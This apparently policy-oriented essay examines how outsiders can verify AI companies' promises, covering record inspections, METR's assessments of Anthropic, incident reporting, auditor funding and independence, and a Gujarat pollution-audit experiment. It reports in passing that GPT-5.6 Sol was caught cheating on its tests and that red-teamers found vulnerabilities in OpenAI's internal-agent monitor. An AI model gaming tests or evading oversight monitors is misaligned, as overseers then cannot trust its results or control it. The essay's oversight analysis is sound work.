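### Inspecting internal records

Company records can answer some questions that no test of the model can. For an output limit, they show which customers have exemptions, how often the filters stopped real users, and whether managers saw a bad test result and released the model anyway. For a data limit, an inspector can draw random documents from the training set and trace each one to its source. If one document in 100,000 breaks the limit, a sample of about 300,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

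Outsiders who check a sample of a company's training data could miss a second collection that the company keeps hidden. Computing records can help reveal it. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the machines' logs record 7.2 × 10²⁴, about 2 trillion tokens' worth of training is unaccounted for. The company would have to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause such as a failed run.

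This check would catch a large hidden dataset but miss a small one, because a billion tokens of users' chats would add only 0.01% to the total. To enforce a limit on chats, an inspector has to examine the storage systems to see who copied what. A deletion promise is easier to check. Outsiders can open 100 accounts, delete their chats, wait until the promised period ends, and have the inspector search for those chats, including in backups.

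#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a detailed inspection of Anthropic's records on 5 November 2026. It covered the speed of the company's research, which an inspector would have to measure under an agreement to pace frontier AI development. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

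Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time.

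Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Anyone trying to account for training data would need similar records.

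Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had been more open about whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning so that it could assess this risk for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Companies may share evidence of misbehaviour more readily because, although it is embarrassing, it doesn't teach rivals to train better models.

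The access to Anthropic exposed a difference between its public and private statements. In August the company's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

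METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have worked that out.

METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, which it judged did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Outsiders who can read the argument closely may find such faults without seeing confidential information.

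Inspectors can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them from within. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified the repairs. Under a shared limit, inspectors would need to return to check such repairs.

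### Incident reports and staff disclosures

An incident report describes what went wrong in real use, where the results can't be skewed by prompts that are recognizable as tests. For output limits, it can reveal a failure that testers didn't think to look for. For data limits, it might disclose that a company trained on chats by mistake, or that someone stole them. But the company must first notice the incident and decide that it qualifies for reporting.

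Deadlines for reporting safety incidents vary. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. These deadlines don't help if the definition of an incident is too narrow, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in California. A shared limit could require companies to report every confirmed breach, whether or not anyone was hurt.

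Outsiders can sometimes investigate after an incident. METR, for example, briefly and independently studied how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators also need to report their own accidents, as AISI did on 4 August when it published an account of its July test.

Outsiders may be most likely to learn of a hidden breach of a data limit from employees. Suppose 20 people know that a company trains on chats it promised not to use, and each has a 3% chance of telling an outsider in any quarter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells in a given quarter is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If only five people know, it falls to about 14%. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same fear of a lawsuit can silence all of them.

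Contracts often add to that fear. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. Secretly training on chats would break a voluntary promise, but it would be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation of the act, so an employee who disclosed it might have to rely on other laws. Companies that sign a shared limit could close this gap by waiving confidentiality for anyone who reports a breach to a named body. That body would need a way to check a report before accusing anyone, because a single employee may misunderstand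 what she has seen.

### Graded levels of audit assurance

When a company announces that it has passed an audit, the public needs to know how thorough the audit was. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for such audits. In January 2026 he and his co-authors proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

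| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about particular systems | The best of existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a wider look at the organisation | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
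| 4 | Evidence good enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* calls the assurance at level 4 "treaty-grade", meaning roughly that hostile states could rely on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. Auditors would carry out deep reviews at regular intervals and after a major release or a serious incident, and between reviews software would monitor the parts that change quickly. They also propose an official body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

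The scale shows that audits can differ widely in how much assurance they give. At level 1, an auditor checking a promise not to train on chats must largely take the company's word for which datasets exist. Only level 4 would rule out a well-hidden dataset, and nobody can yet provide that level. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts as well as the public text, but METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The signatories of the White House accord promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but the accord does not set a level of assurance for them.

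Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, though they openly acknowledge how little the lower levels can establish.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies' strongest objection is that inspections expose trade secrets. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Disclosure can also reduce safety, since helping rivals catch up can make a race more dangerous.

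Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. They would give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a summary. This solves the problem of access, but the public must still trust the auditor, just as METR's readers must trust METR. A second auditor could examine the same evidence and announce only whether it agrees with the first.

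Companies also have a better reason for secrecy about some limits than about others. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors. But they would learn nothing about building models from a yes-or-no answer on whether it trained on chats that users had withheld.

Each outsider with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, but testers seldom need a copy and can work on the company's own machines. The risk of an accident during the test deserves at least as much attention as the risk of theft. AISI has tightened its isolation and monitoring of models under test, and Anthropic notes that the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

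The cost of inspections looks modest for large developers. METR's eleven-week inspection at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks of work. Two such inspections a year at each of the accord's six signatories would occupy about seven people full time. Ten times that effort would still cost little compared with what these companies spend on computing, but finding 70 people with the right skills would be difficult. If auditors hire too quickly, inspections could become the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

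### Who can make each check

| Check | Who can do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing policies with older versions | A think tank alone | Shows promises only |
| Testing the public product | A think tank alone, for most subjects | Terms of service, and laws against creating some material |
| Planting sentences on websites | A think tank working with site owners | A negative result proves little |
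| Testing before release or without safeguards | An evaluator or government institute | The company must agree, unless a law requires the test |
| Tracing training data and deleted chats | An auditor | The company may hide records |
| Obtaining evidence a company refuses to share | A state | Needs legal powers and expert staff |
| Requiring incident reports and protecting staff | A state | Needs clear legal definitions |

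A think tank has no power over the companies, but it can still check some limits, especially those on outputs. It could send the chatbots 3,000 new prompts a month, have a few specialists grade the replies, and publish a running record of how each company's chatbot handles one subject. It could also receive tips from employees, though it can't protect them from dismissal. It can do little to check limits on chats or licensed archives without an auditor.

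An auditor that needs a company's consent sees only what the company lets it see. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not with Nvidia or xAI, two of the accord's signatories. As Bot Mutiny notes, METR recognises that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Only a state can force a company to disclose information it refuses to share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for giving METR access, and endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report and whatever else it knows. A subpoena could produce the redacted pages, but legislators would still need people who understand them, such as METR's staff, who have already read much of the evidence.

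## Who pays the think tank, and how it stays independent

The people best able to check an AI company usually need something from it. A research body may rely on the company's money, or on access that the company can withdraw. Its staff may have worked for the company or hope to work there, and its confidentiality terms may let the company edit what the research body publishes.

### Four kinds of dependence

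In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test that December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, later admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI also had much of the problem set and its solutions. The score may have been sound, but readers lacked information they needed to judge it.

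Organisations that refuse company money need other donors, and many in this field rely on a small group of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has long funded work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the same complaint about many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Such donors have no obvious reason to protect a developer, but they may be slow to fund someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

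Dependence on companies for access can threaten a think tank's independence more than dependence on them for money. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let each of the four companies withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relations with them. In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

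People also move between the companies and the bodies that check them. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. In 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI developers. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

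METR (2026) gives the clearest account of confidentiality terms, from its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Both sides understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions or its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

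OpenAI let METR report an embarrassing result, that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. This is some evidence that OpenAI used its veto sparingly, although a veto can also discourage an evaluator from writing something in the first place.

### How existing bodies pay their way

The table compares five bodies that do quite different work. The Ditchley figures come from the entry *The Ditchley Foundation* in the Charity Commission's register of English charities. Apollo Research and METR both test models, but Apollo's view of payment, set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), is the opposite of METR's.

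| Body | Where its money comes from | What it refuses or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute; a small contract with the European AI Office | Takes no money from AI companies, and no gifts made or directed by frontier developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from the organisations it works for | No fees that depend on the result, and no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates; staff with a financial interest sit out |
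| Ditchley Foundation | Donations and legacies, £1.04 million of its £1.31 million income in the year to March 2022; also private events and investments | Must serve the public benefit as a charity, but charity law allows company donations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Admits only frontier developers as members |
| Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute | An endowment and gifts, including unrestricted money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Discloses these gifts in its articles on technology and states that they don't influence its findings |

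METR has the strictest rule, yet in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it also acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from the companies, which give it use of their models that it would otherwise have to buy. Its published ban covers employees but doesn't mention investors. One of its supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

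Apollo's rules stop a company from paying for a particular answer. They can't stop it from hiring someone else next time.

Ditchley spent £3.12 million in the year shown, about £1.8 million more than its income. A convenor with a deficit that large has reason to avoid offending any possible donor. The figures are too old to show who paid for the talks behind the Dumfries House Principles.

Some restrictions on donations are too vague for anyone to check. On its *Funders* page, a research lab at Stanford Graduate School of Business names Microsoft Research among its donors and promises to accept only donations that preserve its independence. An outsider can catch METR accepting money from Google but can't easily tell whether a donation has preserved a lab's independence. The think tank New America had received more than $21 million from Google and the family foundation of its chairman, Eric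 Schmidt, when it parted in 2017 with a team that had praised a European fine on Google. New America denied that Google had anything to do with it, and outsiders couldn't establish whether that was true.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in western India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

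Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
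- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

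Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly about plants under the new rules. So the improvement came from the changed incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

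Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because they put less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

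Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to show whether the people doing the repeat checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

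### What carries over to AI

The White House accord lets each developer choose and hire its own auditor, which is how Gujarat's audits worked before the experiment. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and their reputations are worth more than those of a small audit firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors honest where there are few of them, but add that it wasn't enough in American finance, where a few large firms dominated auditing and credit ratings.

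Paying auditors from a central pool solves only part of the problem, because AI auditors would still depend on the company for access. Changing who pays would not solve this for METR, which takes no fee and still softened its report to protect its access. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could take a sample at the outlet pipe, but an AI auditor needs the company's computers, logs and staff.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI. Two laboratories can sample the same drain ten days apart and compare the results with a written limit. But judging whether a company's research has doubled in speed is more subjective, and two honest teams may disagree. Repeat checks would work best for fixed tests, such as measuring the share of harmful answers a model gives to a secret set of questions.

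There are also very few AI evaluators, whereas the experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Nobody can cut off a frontier developer's electricity for a bad audit. Without penalties, honest reports might inform the public but not change what the companies do.

### Rules for an independent body

An independent body needs money that no company can cut off. An endowment would provide this, but a body that spends $10 million a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually would need $250 million at the start. A compulsory levy requires no starting capital. The board that writes American accounting standards relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms until a 2002 law replaced them with a fee on listed companies. A similar levy on AI companies could rise with their revenue and go into a common pool. A legislature would have to impose it, and until then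 a voluntary pool would last only as long as its largest contributors wanted it to.

The trustees of the pool, not the companies, should assign the evaluators. They would first exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, since a pure lottery would often pick such people, and then draw at random from the rest. Rotating evaluators wastes time because each new team has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, a team replaced every year spends a quarter of its time learning, and a team replaced every three years spends a twelfth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for the same reason.

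Before the work begins, the contract should list the models, records and staff that evaluators can use, and for how long. If a company withdraws anything on the list, the think tank should announce it at once. Some of the companies that joined METR's exercise might have refused to take part on those terms, and only a law could compel them. Wide access also makes the evaluator worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried in May to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. It has its security tested at least once a year (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), and a small think tank would struggle to afford similar protection.

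The evaluators should decide what to publish. A company could have, say, 14 days to request cuts, but only to protect trade secrets, security or personal data, and it could never have a conclusion removed. The published report would mark each cut and give the reason. Anthropic came fairly close to this in March 2026. It had removed five passages from its public report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and it gave them to METR so that METR could judge the full text (METR, 2026). However, companies may tell evaluators less if they can't control what is published.

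Staff should declare past employers, shares, close personal ties and any job talks with a company they assess, and should withdraw from the assessment where the tie is strong. They could also agree not to join that company for a year afterwards. These rules intrude on people's private lives and shrink an already small pool of candidates, and the think tank would have to pay more to attract people who accept them.

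Outsiders should repeat a random share of the body's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This costs money and lets more people see confidential material. Reviewers from the same small field may also be lenient with people who will later review them, so at least some should come from other fields, such as accounting or nuclear safety.

### Researchers who test without permission

A researcher with an ordinary account needs no access agreement, so the company doesn't get to approve the draft. But it can close the account or sue. In late 2023 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he posted images he had made with the generator that closely copied film stills.

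American law gives such researchers only patchy protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It also isn't clear that asking a chatbot for harmful advice counts as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans.

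That same year, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. A law could require the same. It might protect researchers who use their own accounts, don't touch other users' data, and tell the company about a dangerous flaw some weeks before publishing it.

Because criminals would also claim to be researchers, a researcher could file a test plan and account details with a university or think tank in advance. The company would learn of them only if it closed the account, and would then have to restore it unless the researcher had departed from the plan. Registration takes time, and the company might still have to block some answers about weapons, no matter who asked. A promise to restore accounts could not override criminal law, so tests for child abuse images would still need official authorisation.

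### Whether independence costs too much expertise

Most people who know how frontier models work learned it at frontier companies. A body that excluded all of them, refused confidential information and took no favours would be clearly independent, but it might miss the most important problems. Barnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. Money helps with salaries, but a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* still describes METR and similar bodies as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

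Close ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. One of METR's criticisms of the company's February risk report was that it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before taking it over completely, an omission that someone outside the field might not have noticed.

This is a good argument for hiring people from the industry, but a poor one for letting companies choose the evaluator, end the work quietly or approve the report, since none of those powers makes an evaluator more expert. METR doesn't present itself as a substitute for formal oversight, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never meant to claim it was providing any.

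A think tank could divide the work between former developers, who would run the tests and explain the results, and people with no ties to the company, who would choose the questions, decide on requested cuts to the report and sign it. The people without ties would sometimes misunderstand a technical point, so the testers would need the right to publish a dissent. For limits on outputs, the think tank could also run its own tests through ordinary accounts, and it could continue these if a company stopped cooperating.
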